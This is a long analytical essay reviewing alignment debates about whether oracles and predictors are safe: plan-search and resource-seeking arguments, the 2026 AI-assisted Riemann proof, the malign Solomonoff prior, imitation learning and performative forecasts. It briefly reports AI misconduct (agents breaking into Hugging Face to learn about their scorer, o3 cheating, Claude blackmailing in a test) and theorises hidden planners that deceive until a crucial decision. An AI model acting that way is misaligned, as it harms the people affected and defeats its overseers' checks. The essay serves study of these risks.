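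Suppose an oracle's makers have done all they can to make it honest and easy to inspect, and they ask it how to cure cancer. Most possible plans would fail. Wentworth argued that most of the plans that would succeed involve gaining resources, because resources help with nearly any goal (the idea behind instrumental convergence). He also argued that most ways of gaining resources are hostile to people, because a plan must meet a great many conditions to respect everything people value. All of this applies before anyone has chosen a plan or acted on one, so Wentworth thought the danger lay in the search for a plan that works, whether or not an agent does the searching.

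### Counting the plans

Raemon gives no numbers, but some invented ones make the argument easier to check. Suppose that each plan is a long string of 0s and 1s and that every string is equally likely. A condition takes n bits to specify if one string in 2ⁿ meets it. Let "gain enough resources to find a cure" take 30 bits, and "in a way people accept" another 300. Then:

share of all plans that gain the resources = 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion

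share of those plans that people would accept = 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about one in 2 × 10⁹⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could find an acceptable plan by reading through the list. The 30 bits matter for the claim that most successful plans gain resources. If it takes 200 bits to specify a harmless treatment directly, plans that gain resources outnumber direct treatments by 2¹⁷⁰ to one.

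However, an acceptable plan that gains resources takes 330 bits in all, so nearly all the acceptable plans are direct treatments. A good plan would be much easier to find if people could restrict the search to direct treatments. A commenter, Dweomite, suggested that "hard problems" may just be those where a plan becomes much longer if it can't delegate the work to a powerful optimizer.

The result also depends on treating every string as equally likely. Another commenter, tailcalled, pointed out that "most plans" has no meaning in an infinite space without a way to weight the plans, and that the weights depend on how a plan can affect the world. Suppose the search covers chemical mixtures to inject into a patient. A mixture containing tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure would qualify, but it would need an enormous number of parts to fit together. A much more likely failure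 is a drug that kills both the cancer and the patient. If the search instead covers programs to run on a server, a program has to gain a lot of influence before it can affect a patient, and gaining more is then a small step.

A language model weights plans differently again, because it learned from human writing, in which people trying to cure cancer apply for grants and run clinical trials, and hardly ever stage a coup. The model has already learned most of the 300 bits in the example from its training text. This doesn't make its plans safe, because very few ordinary plans would cure cancer, and somebody has to select the ones that would. Suppose that one in a billion of the model's plans would succeed through research and one in a trillion by seizing resources. About one successful plan in 1,000 would then be hostile. If the two rates were reversed, about 999 in 1,000 would be. We can't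 learn which case is closer to the truth by counting strings, and reinforcement learning may change the answer by moving a model away from human habits.

### Picking out the good plans

Having people read the oracle's plans first and reject the hostile ones might not prevent harm. Raemon doubted that people could recognize every hostile plan and thought they would have to read a great many plans to find a good one. Training the oracle to output only reasonable-seeming plans might not help either, because it might learn to produce dangerous plans that seem reasonable.

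Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, didn't see why the rarity of good plans mattered so much. If one plan in 100 is good, finding it takes about 7 bits of selection, and if one in ten billion is good, it takes about 33. Steinhardt thought that anyone who could tell good plans from bad could train a model to produce good ones. Oliver Habryka objected that if it takes ten hours to judge a plan, judging 100 million would take about 100,000 years. Steinhardt replied that training doesn't have to wait for a perfect example. Researchers had taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one, and such comparisons are informative from the start. Steinhardt guessed that finding good plans would take between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, but saw this as a matter of cost and engineering.

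Habryka was not persuaded, because people can recognize solutions to many problems that they cannot train a machine to solve. One of his examples was breaking into a computer system, which now favours Steinhardt, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four years later.

Another commenter, JBlack, raised a problem that better training may not fix. If harmful plans outnumber good ones by 10⁵⁰ to one, and checkers mistake a harmful plan for a good one only once in a million times, 10⁴⁴ harmful plans would still pass for every good one. At a ratio of only 100 to one, the same checkers would pass 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. Steinhardt answered that people can check their work and combine several sources of information. JBlack replied that the checks are not independent, so a plan that gets past one may well get past the others. This is a severe form of the optimizer's curse,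 and its severity depends on the ratio of harmful to good plans. Alex Turner, who later turned against counting arguments, thought that even 10⁵⁰ might be too low, but that figure also comes from counting possibilities without considering which ones a trained system would propose.

### Plans that have to react

Soares added in the same discussion that an oracle usually cannot write out a full plan for a hard task, because the world is too large and chaotic. A biologist, for example, chooses each experiment after seeing the result of the last. If a project has 20 experiments with ten possible results each, a complete plan would need 10²⁰ branches. A surprising result may also force the biologist to rethink the theory, so the oracle would have to do that rethinking in advance for a huge number of results that never occur. The oracle could instead write a much shorter plan, "do the experiments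 and think about the results", but then somebody or something has to do the thinking. Soares calls that thinker a reasoner and describes it as a way of compressing a plan.

If someone asks for a plan to do something hard, the oracle may be useless because it finds nothing or runs out of time and memory. It may propose a plan that includes running a reasoner, and people must then make sure that the reasoner is safe. Or it may ask for fresh observations at every step and recommend one action at a time, which makes the oracle itself the reasoner. Calling it an oracle then only obscures that it is the system people need to align. Soares allowed that curing cancer might be an exception, because an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

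Richard Korzekwa questioned how general this was, since a good coach could probably write instructions for beating a particular weak chess player. That led to a long exchange about whether a superintelligence could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. One proposal was to fill the book with lines that leave the opponent little choice. Martin Randall calculated that if each move in a 40-move line is 98 percent predictable, the game will follow the whole line only about 45 percent of the time. The commenter who had defended the proposal then gave it up. Soares agreed with Korzekwa that some plans can be shortened without a full reasoner, but said the important thing to know about a plan is what kind of thinking it relies on.

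The agents of 2026 largely bear out Soares's argument, since they get through long tasks by looking at each result before choosing the next step. Soares also expected the first capable reasoner to come from training an active system in many environments, rather than from an oracle designing such a reasoner. Developers now train agents in many environments, although the underlying models first learned from text.

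The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the argument also assumes the goal stays fixed while the plan unfolds. That is roughly true of someone who spends five minutes cleaning a kitchen, but someone who spends months looking for a job may want a different kind of job by the end. People are very good at finding ways to get what they want, even though what they want keeps changing in response to experience and to other people. A trained AI might be similar. This objection applies less to a classic oracle, which has to answer a fixed question.

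### Ngo's substitution test

Ngo tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a Shakespeare-level poem
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same wording in every case, but it is clearly wrong about chess. Ngo thought it was very likely wrong about the poem and probably wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, but conceded that it might be right about the galaxy. Anyone who applies it to curing cancer therefore has to explain why that is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess. It isn't enough to point out that people need a lot of agency to do it, because evolution shaped people poorly for many kinds of abstract thinking. That is why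 a fairly simple machine can beat them at chess, and a machine might similarly cure cancer with less agency than a person would need.

Some commenters answered that a very powerful AI would be dangerous even if it only wanted to win at chess. It might drug the grandmaster it was playing, or protect its servers against anyone trying to switch it off. Martin Randall imagined an oracle that advises a player to ask a grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realizes the player knows about an affair and loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic AI would do undesirable things when given almost any task, but said that this was little help because he wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. If people could build a system that solved the alignment problem before they built one good at taking over the world, they would be in a much better position.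 Yudkowsky thought this unlikely because he considered intelligence and agency closely linked.

### Isolation from the world

The commenter DaemonicSigil suggested that safety depends on how isolated a task is from the real world as well as on how easy it is. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably do it, whereas founding a company is hard and involves constant dealings with the world. Ngo accepted this but asked why the danger should begin at a particular level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knew the threshold, but thought that founding a company with a real product and many competitors was above it, because an AI that can work out how to outwit competitors is close to realizing that it could outwit people in general.

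Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that a system's safety depends on what it can consider. A chess program is safe because its designers can describe its whole world. A person told to win at chess would buy a copy of a strong chess program, and a general AI might look for similar shortcuts. Building on this argument, Garrett Baker, co-author of the essay against argmax agents, said a system would be safe to use if its designers could either fully state what they want in every part of the world it can model or verify that its recommendations will not cause a disaster.

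Isolation can thus refer to the subject of a task or to the system doing it, and one can be isolated when the other is not. The Riemann hypothesis is about numbers, but a program trying to prove it may have internet access and benefit from more computing power. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) recalls a hypothetical AI from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that is asked to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Bostrom's scenario makes the problem sound as dangerous as any on Ngo's list, whereas DaemonicSigil's reasoning implies that it is about as dangerous as chess.

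### The mathematical results of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is a much better test than the chess and poetry tasks on Ngo's list, because Deep Blue had won at chess long before he wrote it and people have no agreed way to decide whether a poem is as good as Shakespeare. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that, for a certain function, all the zeros that determine how the prime numbers are distributed lie on one line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after compiling the code, using two independent tools to confirm that it proves the right statement, and running the proof through several checkers.

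Six months earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Williams, this was the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, and in October it released hundreds of results at once.

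To answer Ngo's question, we need to know how these systems worked. The most detailed account concerns an earlier, partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of programs. Two of the subagents developed the key ideas, 30 tried and failed to find new ideas, and 13 checked the arguments. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

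Claude did not prove the hypothesis on that occasion, but it did prove that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros are on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6 percent. It then had subagents download 54 papers to check that the result was new, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Reporting a lesser result and recommending human review is closer to nostalgebraist's picture of changing goals than to Bostrom's machine, though one episode is weak evidence.

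Claude also worked with little supervision on a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026).

The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved more human direction. Alpöge, in a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes guiding the work toward a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses the months of expert guidance and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. He may be right about this proof, but many other results needed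 far less help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of the 377 results it counted in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. We still can't tell from this how agentic the systems were, since one prompt can start a team of agents, as Sumner's did.

By any ordinary definition, the Claude systems in Anthropic's account were agents. They worked for a day or more, divided up tasks, ran software and changed course when an approach failed. Ngo, however, used "agency" to mean roughly being better, relative to people, at taking over the world than at other tasks. By that definition, the systems were not very agentic, because their outstanding ability was in mathematics. Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis was therefore correct, and Bostrom's scenario did not come true. But the search was long and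 goal-directed, so the result doesn't support the hope that systems that merely recognize patterns can solve hard problems.

### Why the search was safe

Claude had little reason to seize resources, because Anthropic supplied them. Mowshowitz anticipated this in 2022, writing that someone who already has enough resources for a problem will just solve it. Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power went into the proof, as the blog Grey Enlightenment pointed out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). We therefore can't say how close the project came to running short of computing power, which is when Bostrom's scenario would become relevant.

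The grader was also unusually reliable. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so searching for something it will accept means searching for a valid proof, unless the checker has a bug. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) reports that he has never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still built a new checker, along with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, and the community used it on Alpöge's code. In mathematics, then, people have nearly eliminated the grader errors that make the argmax box dangerous.

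Nobody has read the whole Riemann proof, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". People can still accept the proof safely, because its validity does not depend on what happens when someone uses it. Carrying out a 17-million-line plan for curing cancer that nobody had fully read or understood would be reckless, because no checker can certify that a plan will have no bad effects. That depends on facts about the world that nobody has written down. Such a plan would therefore fail Baker's condition that people can verify an answer, which the proof satisfies.

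In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. Williams thinks the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The evidence so far is compatible with both views. If Yudkowsky is right, progress will be fastest where good tests exist, and whether the search is safe will depend largely on the quality of the test.

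### Companies, cancer and rivals

The next tasks on Ngo's list have much worse tests. Profit is easy to measure, but a company can increase it by fraud, so a system trained on profit might learn to commit fraud. A cancer drug's effects on patients can take years to appear. People in business and medicine already use AI, but mostly for parts of a job, such as drafting a contract or suggesting a molecule. These uses don't test whether an AI that could do the whole job would be dangerous. No AI is known to have cured cancer or to have founded and run a billion-dollar company by itself. The lack of a cure is weak evidence that AI couldn't find one, because clinical trials would take years even if a model had already suggested the right drug.

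Curing cancer may be the safer of the two problems, because tumours evolve but do not read a company's plans or try to outwit it. Researchers can also break much of the work into narrow searches. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Raemon's post, pointed out that even a machine with unlimited computing power could safely try every arrangement of 100 atoms in a simulated test chamber. The search would not favour a drug that made people careless about AI, because the simulation contains no people. Somebody would still have to make the drug, test it on patients and pay for the trials. Tailcalled expected the economic value of such work to push people toward building general agents.

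A company has rivals, and a plan that deceives or weakens them may well work best. An AI running a company would have a use for power from the start, and it could not settle for a fixed supply of resources if its competitors kept adding to theirs. The mathematical results provide no evidence about this, because nobody was working against Claude. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, believed they had an opponent, the automated scorer, and they broke into another company's computers mainly to learn more about the scorer.

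## The Solomonoff predictor: can hostile hypotheses capture its forecasts?

An oracle that outputs plans has to search for one that works, but a predictor only estimates what will come next. Solomonoff induction is the purest example, since it takes no actions and has no goals. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that its forecasts could still serve the goals of intelligent beings inside some of the programs it weighs. If he is right, even an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would be unsafe to consult about an important decision.

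### How planners get into the prior

The fullest version of the argument is Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which introduces it with an invented programming language. Programmers using this language must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program is to type the command "exec" in this repeated form, which runs ordinary Python, and put the program after it in quotation marks. If the invented language had safety features that Python lacked, the shortest programs would bypass them. The universal prior similarly favours the shortest program that gives the right output, however roundabout its method.

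Suppose the task is to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and then locate the keyboard in it. The second program might be shorter, because the universe may have begun in a state that is easier to describe than a room with a person in it. It would take much longer to run, but the universal prior doesn't depend on running time. A program could even simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and output what the simulated person types.

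Some universes have very short descriptions. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, and programmers competing to write short code have fitted the rules into as few as 6 bytes. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule about which cell to read and how often, for a total of 16. This estimate is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, so Xu allows anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes. Even 1,000 bytes is far less than the million or more bytes of information that Xu guesses the predictor would have received before an important decision.

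If planners evolve in such a universe, they may discover how simple its physics is and realize that their world is one of the programs in the universal prior. They could then work out who elsewhere might use the prior to make important choices, and what data those people would have. They could also guess which features of their world a short program would be likely to print, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. By controlling those features, they could make the program print the decision-maker's data correctly up to the crucial moment, and then whatever continuation suited them. If someone was using the predictor to decide which software to run, for example, the forecast might favour software that serves the planners.

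The planners' program is a mathematical object. Its output contributes to the prior whether or not any computer has ever run it, and no signal passes between the two worlds.

### What the hostile program saves

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how a hostile program could outweigh an honest one. Suppose the honest program takes 500 bits, with 200 for the laws of physics and 300 to locate a particular camera and read its data. The hostile program also takes 200 bits to describe a universe, a place to read its output, and planners who decide to interfere. The planners must then happen to copy our camera's data rather than some other stream. This choice adds bits, because the program has to include the coin tosses that lead to it.

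If the planners chose among all possible streams, hitting on ours would cost another 300 bits. But they care only about data that somebody uses for an important decision. If one stream in a million qualifies, ignoring the rest saves 20 bits, and the hostile program takes 480 bits in all. Then

2⁻⁴⁸⁰ / 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

The hostile program starts with about a million times the weight of the honest one, and observation can't change that ratio while both print the same data. When their outputs differ, the predictor gives the hostile program's continuation a probability of about 99.9999 percent, if no other programs matter. Xu guesses that planners could ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in 1,000 decisions, which would save 30 to 40 bits.

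If a programmer adds a switch to an honest program, so that it predicts correctly only up to some point, the program becomes longer than one that just keeps predicting correctly. In Christiano's argument, however, the planners think of the switch themselves, so the program does not have to specify it.

### What the error bound allows

Solomonoff induction comes with a strong guarantee, which *Learning Universal Predictors* states as follows. Let μ be the true probability distribution of the data, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the predictor gives each possible next symbol and that symbol's true probability, and square it. Then

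expected total of these squares, over all symbols and all steps ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

The total covers an infinite future but cannot exceed a fixed number, so the forecasts must become almost perfect in the long run. If the honest program takes 500 bits, the limit is about 347. A forecast that gives the wrong bit probability 1 adds 2 to the total. The theorem therefore allows up to 173 such mistakes, and it does not restrict when they happen.

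The honest program's starting probability, about one in a million, limits how much damage the hostile 480-bit program can do. Whenever the predictor gives probability q to the bit that actually comes next, Bayes's rule divides the honest program's probability by q. Since no probability can exceed 1, these divisions can raise it by a factor of at most a million in total. Twenty forecasts that gave the correct bit an even chance would reach that limit, and so would one forecast that gave it a chance of one in a million. The hostile program can therefore cause one disastrous error before the predictor rules it out.

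One error is enough if it leads to something irreversible. Some errors may also go uncorrected because nobody checks them. If people ask what would happen under each of two policies, they will see only the results of the policy they choose, so a false forecast about the other won't count against the hostile program. In the discussion under Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), a commenter made both points and said they might pay $400 for an explanation of why such bounds would exclude hostile programs.

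### Could the planners do it?

The planners would have to understand other civilizations well enough to know what data they will have and which decisions will matter. Although the universal prior ignores running time, the planners would have other uses for their computers. Xu replies that the effort required is roughly fixed and that the planners could spread it over many targets. Christiano adds that they could choose at random whether to make the attempt, with a probability of only 1 percent. This would reduce their program's weight by about 7 bits, so a 20-bit lead would shrink to 13 bits.

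Planners in different universes would also want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. Xu answers that weight falls exponentially with program length, so a single simple universe may dominate. Even if 100 universes had equal influence, each could make the attempt with 1 percent probability and face little competition when it did. But each would have to trust the others to show the same restraint, without any communication. Xu also says the scheme would fail if every civilization realized that the prior was dangerous and avoided it, because planners would have nobody to influence.

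Michael Cohen, who had argued that advanced agents would seize their reward, doubted that planners could control the output of the machine simulating them at all. In Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), the planners' universe runs on the machine's work tapes, while the machine prints on a separate tape that nothing in that universe can read. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one prints a 0, so the planners have almost no idea how their actions affect the output. Christiano replied that this makes things just as hard for the honest program. A camera on Earth is also an arbitrary place to read data from, and its makers weren't trying to make it easy to find, whereas planners could try many channels at once.

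Cohen had a better objection. The planners' advantage comes from considering only important streams of data, but a program could choose among important streams directly, with no planners in it and so nobody to betray the user. Cohen estimated the cost of the planners' route at 96 bits:

- 18 for planners to evolve
- 18 for the machine not to have started printing before they are ready
- 40 for a correct guess about how to control the output
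- 15 for a decision to copy important data
- 5 for a decision to deceive

The direct program would take about 30 bits. Both would then need the same number of further bits to pick out our camera, so the direct program would get 2⁶⁶, or about 70 billion billion, times as much weight. But the ranges around these guesses were wide. At the ends most favourable to the planners, their route takes 47 bits and the direct one takes 100. Christiano thought that whatever a direct program might search for, planners could build something easier to describe, such as a beacon. The two sides disagree about the lengths of programs that nobody has written, and neither can measure them.

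### Planners and an uncomputable prior

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The planners live inside a program, and no program can compute the universal prior or simulate a world in which someone uses it. The planners can therefore influence the universal prior but can't work out what influence they want. They could simulate people using a practical approximation, and so work out how they want to influence it. But they would have little influence over it, because a practical approximation would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a universe before printing anything useful is extremely slow.

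A commenter replied that planners need to understand the predictor but don't have to simulate it. For example, an expert competing with nine others to advise a government can work out how to win its trust without building a copy of it. The commenter also defended the usual practice of solving the ideal case first and then correcting for the differences.

Nostalgebraist answered that the practice works only if small differences have small effects. For example, a model of the air around a wing gets the forces on the wing wrong if it leaves out a layer that behaves differently from the rest, however thin that layer is. The planners' approximation of the prior would contain worlds with their own, coarser approximations, and so on. Nobody has shown that the errors stay small through all these levels. The commenter agreed that this was the central question, but pointed out that chess programs manage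 with a crude model of what their opponents are thinking. Until someone writes a formal model of the planners' situation, Christiano's conclusion is only a conjecture, even about the ideal predictor.

### A simpler argument about simulations

David Matolcsi thinks the problem does not depend on the universal prior. His *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilization is demanding territory, and people ask the oracle whether their President, looking back in ten years, will approve of having fought or of having given in. By any normal calculation, the President is more likely to approve of having fought. But simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so the oracle reasons that there may be millions of simulations for every real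 case. It also guesses that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and would show it an approving President only if it advised surrender. It therefore predicts that the President will approve of having surrendered.

Matolcsi mostly blames the question people asked the oracle. They asked only for probabilities, but they should care about probabilities weighted by what is at stake. A decision in the real world may determine the future of whole planets, while one in a brief simulation affects very little. The argument uses the universal prior only because counting real and simulated observers doesn't work in an infinite universe, and the prior is one way to weigh them.

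This version avoids the dispute about program lengths, but it requires guesses about how many simulations exist and what the simulators want. A commenter under Wyeth's essay objected that the idea that we live in a simulation is compatible with anything we might observe, so we can't infer from it what the simulators value. Matolcsi doesn't recommend acting differently because of the argument, and admits the argument probably won't matter in the real world for some time.

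Vanessa Kosoy, in a review under Xu's essay, also thought the danger extended beyond Solomonoff induction to any powerful AI that preferred simple explanations, framed its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and could reason about what other civilizations would do. Another commenter was confident that no argument about distant simulators could persuade a person to stab their family. Kosoy replied that people have done strange things because they believed in heaven and hell.

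Wyeth had long rejected Christiano's argument on the grounds that Solomonoff induction weighs evidence correctly, so if it concluded that it was probably in a simulation, people should conclude the same. Wyeth changed position after noticing that the universal prior leaves out something we know, which is that anything making predictions about our universe is a physical object within it. Under this prior, the data could be coming from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from sensors attached to a reasoner. The hostile program can leave out much of this information, because planners would simulate only places where someone is making decisions. AIXI is also wrongly modeled as separate from the world, which is why it may fail to protect its own hardware from a falling anvil.

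Wyeth now sees no obvious logical error in the argument but doubts that all its conditions hold. The planners' universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power to spare. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes. The decision-maker's world must be computable, and the predictor must be able to reason about the planners. Only a few moments can have descriptions short enough to make them easy to single out for attack, so such moments eventually become rare and the predictor learns that no attack is coming. This could take many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not hostile in practice and isn't sure that the question is relevant to aligning AI.

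### Do neural networks approximate the ideal predictor?

The argument can apply to a trained network only if the network weighs explanations roughly as Solomonoff induction does. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs in a language with only seven instructions. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells, and printed up to 256 symbols. All the networks beat a loose benchmark that the researchers calculated from the programs. The largest transformers matched the best possible predictor on simpler data for which that predictor is known, but they did badly on sequences four times as long as their training sequences.

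The network matched the best predictor, which suggests that a network can learn to weigh several explanations at once, as Solomonoff induction does. But the experiment could not have produced Christiano's planners, because a program with 200 memory cells and 1,000 steps cannot simulate a universe in which life evolves.

Other experiments show that networks can learn general computation. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), a small transformer learned to execute programs by being trained on step-by-step records of random programs. With software to manage its working memory, it made no errors on human-written programs, even when the records were up to 60 times longer than those in training. Executing a given program is much easier than finding the programs that could explain some data, so this result has less bearing on the universal prior. *Universal pre-training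 by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that training a model on the output of random computations helps it learn later tasks, whatever those tasks are.

Young and Witbrock's *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) compares language models to the ideal predictor, as Wan and Mei do. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Young identifies a gap in this work, because Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence and has no training stage. One could join the training documents into one sequence, but their order would then add information that was not in the data.

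Young's alternative assigns weights to many universal priors and adjusts the weights with each document. Its total excess error over a dataset cannot exceed the complexity of the source, so the average per document shrinks toward zero. This is a better model of how a language model learns, but it offers no protection against hostile programs. Young proves that every such predictor is equivalent to some version of Solomonoff induction, and a limit on total error again does not restrict when the errors occur.

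### Limits on computing time

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't simulate a universe for billions of years. Theorists represent such limits with a speed prior, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If the 480-bit hostile program needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps and the 500-bit honest one needs 2⁶⁰, their effective lengths are 580 and 560 bits, and the honest program now has about a million times more weight. Xu expects this rule to penalize planners, because they must evolve, master their physics and study other worlds before they can predict anything.

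An honest program that simulates our physics in full is also very slow. A commenter under Wyeth's essay pointed out that a strict time limit would usually exclude it too, leaving only programs that take shortcuts. A defender of time-limited induction accepted this, since scientists also rely on approximations, and the usual error bound still holds relative to any program that meets the limit. But that bound does not limit when errors occur either, and one of the remaining programs might be a compact planner that does not need a simulated universe to evolve in. Xu also cites an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that favouring speed may not remove wasted computation. The fastest way to solve a problem overall may be a short search that finds a slower method than necessary, and the extra computation could serve some other goal.

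Limits on computing time therefore work much better against planners in distant universes than against a planner that forms inside the network during training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to bound the chance of a dangerous predictor in their 2026 safety case.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that such planners are unlikely to form in a system that learns only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had that control. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be imitating people very badly, and a highly advanced imitator should imitate them well. They then rebut six arguments to the contrary.

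In reply to Christiano, they repeat Cohen's point that a program can choose among important data directly, without planners. They add that if the version with planners were simpler, we should conclude that something like Descartes's demon has been feeding us our experiences.

Two arguments suggest that the imitator might learn to copy the wrong thing. Krueger proposed that "do this optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a person would", so an imitator might learn to act optimally, which could include seizing power. Cohen and Hutter answer that nobody in the training data has ever taken over the world to be sure of finishing a task, and that an AI clever enough to do so could also tell optimal behavior from human behavior. Gwern imagined a model that takes itself for a character in a story about a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take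 over the world, so a faithful imitation of an author won't contain a plan that works.

The other three arguments involve a planner inside the predictor. Yudkowsky suggested that good prediction requires some part of the system to direct its attention, and that this part might seek power to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the computation around it, so it has no reason to adopt a more complicated model in which those choices affect the world. Yudkowsky also argued that anything able to simulate human planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but say that a plan worked out as part of a forecast has no effect unless something carries it out.

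Hubinger and others worried about a planner that imitates people during training, so that training won't alter it, and pursues its own goals afterwards. During training, such a planner would only have to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. Cohen and Hutter think that this job requires no intelligence, and that training would replace the planner with something simpler or turn it to more useful work. They admit that their argument is not conclusive.

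Cohen and Hutter's rebuttals matter more than their opening argument, because training shows only that an imitator is accurate on the examples it has seen. A system indistinguishable from a person in a billion ordinary cases might still fail once, when failing would serve a planner's goals. If planners are as unlikely to form as Cohen and Hutter believe, there is little reason to expect such failures.

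Their conclusion applies only to imitation. Cohen's 2024 work with Bengio and others found that reinforcement learning can exploit an imitator's uncertainty about what people would do. The reply to Gwern is also weaker for harms short of extinction. A model playing a villain could blackmail someone whose emails it can read, as Claude did in Anthropic's test, without having a plan to conquer the world.

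### Looking for strategic errors

A pretrained model that contained a hostile hypothesis would forecast well in general but make errors that pushed important decisions in a consistent direction. Language models make many errors, but a gap in the data or a hard question can explain one without any strategy. The participants in this debate argue from the lengths of hypothetical programs and give no example of a strategic error by a trained model. The cheating by o3 and the attack on Hugging Face are not examples, because those systems had been trained with reinforcement learning and their misconduct was in their actions rather than their forecasts.

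Janus points out that pretraining does not reward a model for influencing what it predicts, which is somewhat reassuring. However, ordinary tests would not detect a planner that behaved well until an important decision arrived. Researchers could compare a model's forecasts on questions whose answers affect a real decision with its forecasts on equally hard questions whose answers do not. If the model's errors leaned in one direction only when a decision was at stake, that would be some evidence of strategy, though the model might instead have learned a bias from what people write about important decisions.

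Christiano's argument is therefore untested on real systems, and its conditions are demanding. The predictor must reason about civilizations that might be simulating it and let that reasoning change its forecasts. Language models can already discuss the idea, since the essays about it are on the internet. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post expected a general AI built from a language model to dismiss such hypotheses, as people do.

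## The predictor whose forecasts change the outcome, and the Scientist AI proposal

Christiano's argument requires hostile planners inside the predictor. A simpler problem arises whenever people act on a forecast, because the forecast can then change the probability of what it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction. For example, an inflation forecast affects what people buy, and a crime forecast affects where the police patrol.

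### A forecast that can start a bank run

Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and nervous readers withdraw their money when p is high. Once the forecast is out, the true probability of a run is

f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

A forecast of 0.2 makes the true probability 0.23, and a forecast of 0.8 makes it 0.77. Only a forecast of 0.5 stays correct after people read it, so it is the only calibrated forecast.

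Now suppose that the newspaper judges its AI by squared error. The error is (1 − p)² if there is a run and p² if there isn't, so on average it is

f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p² = 0.05 + 0.8 × p × (1 − p)

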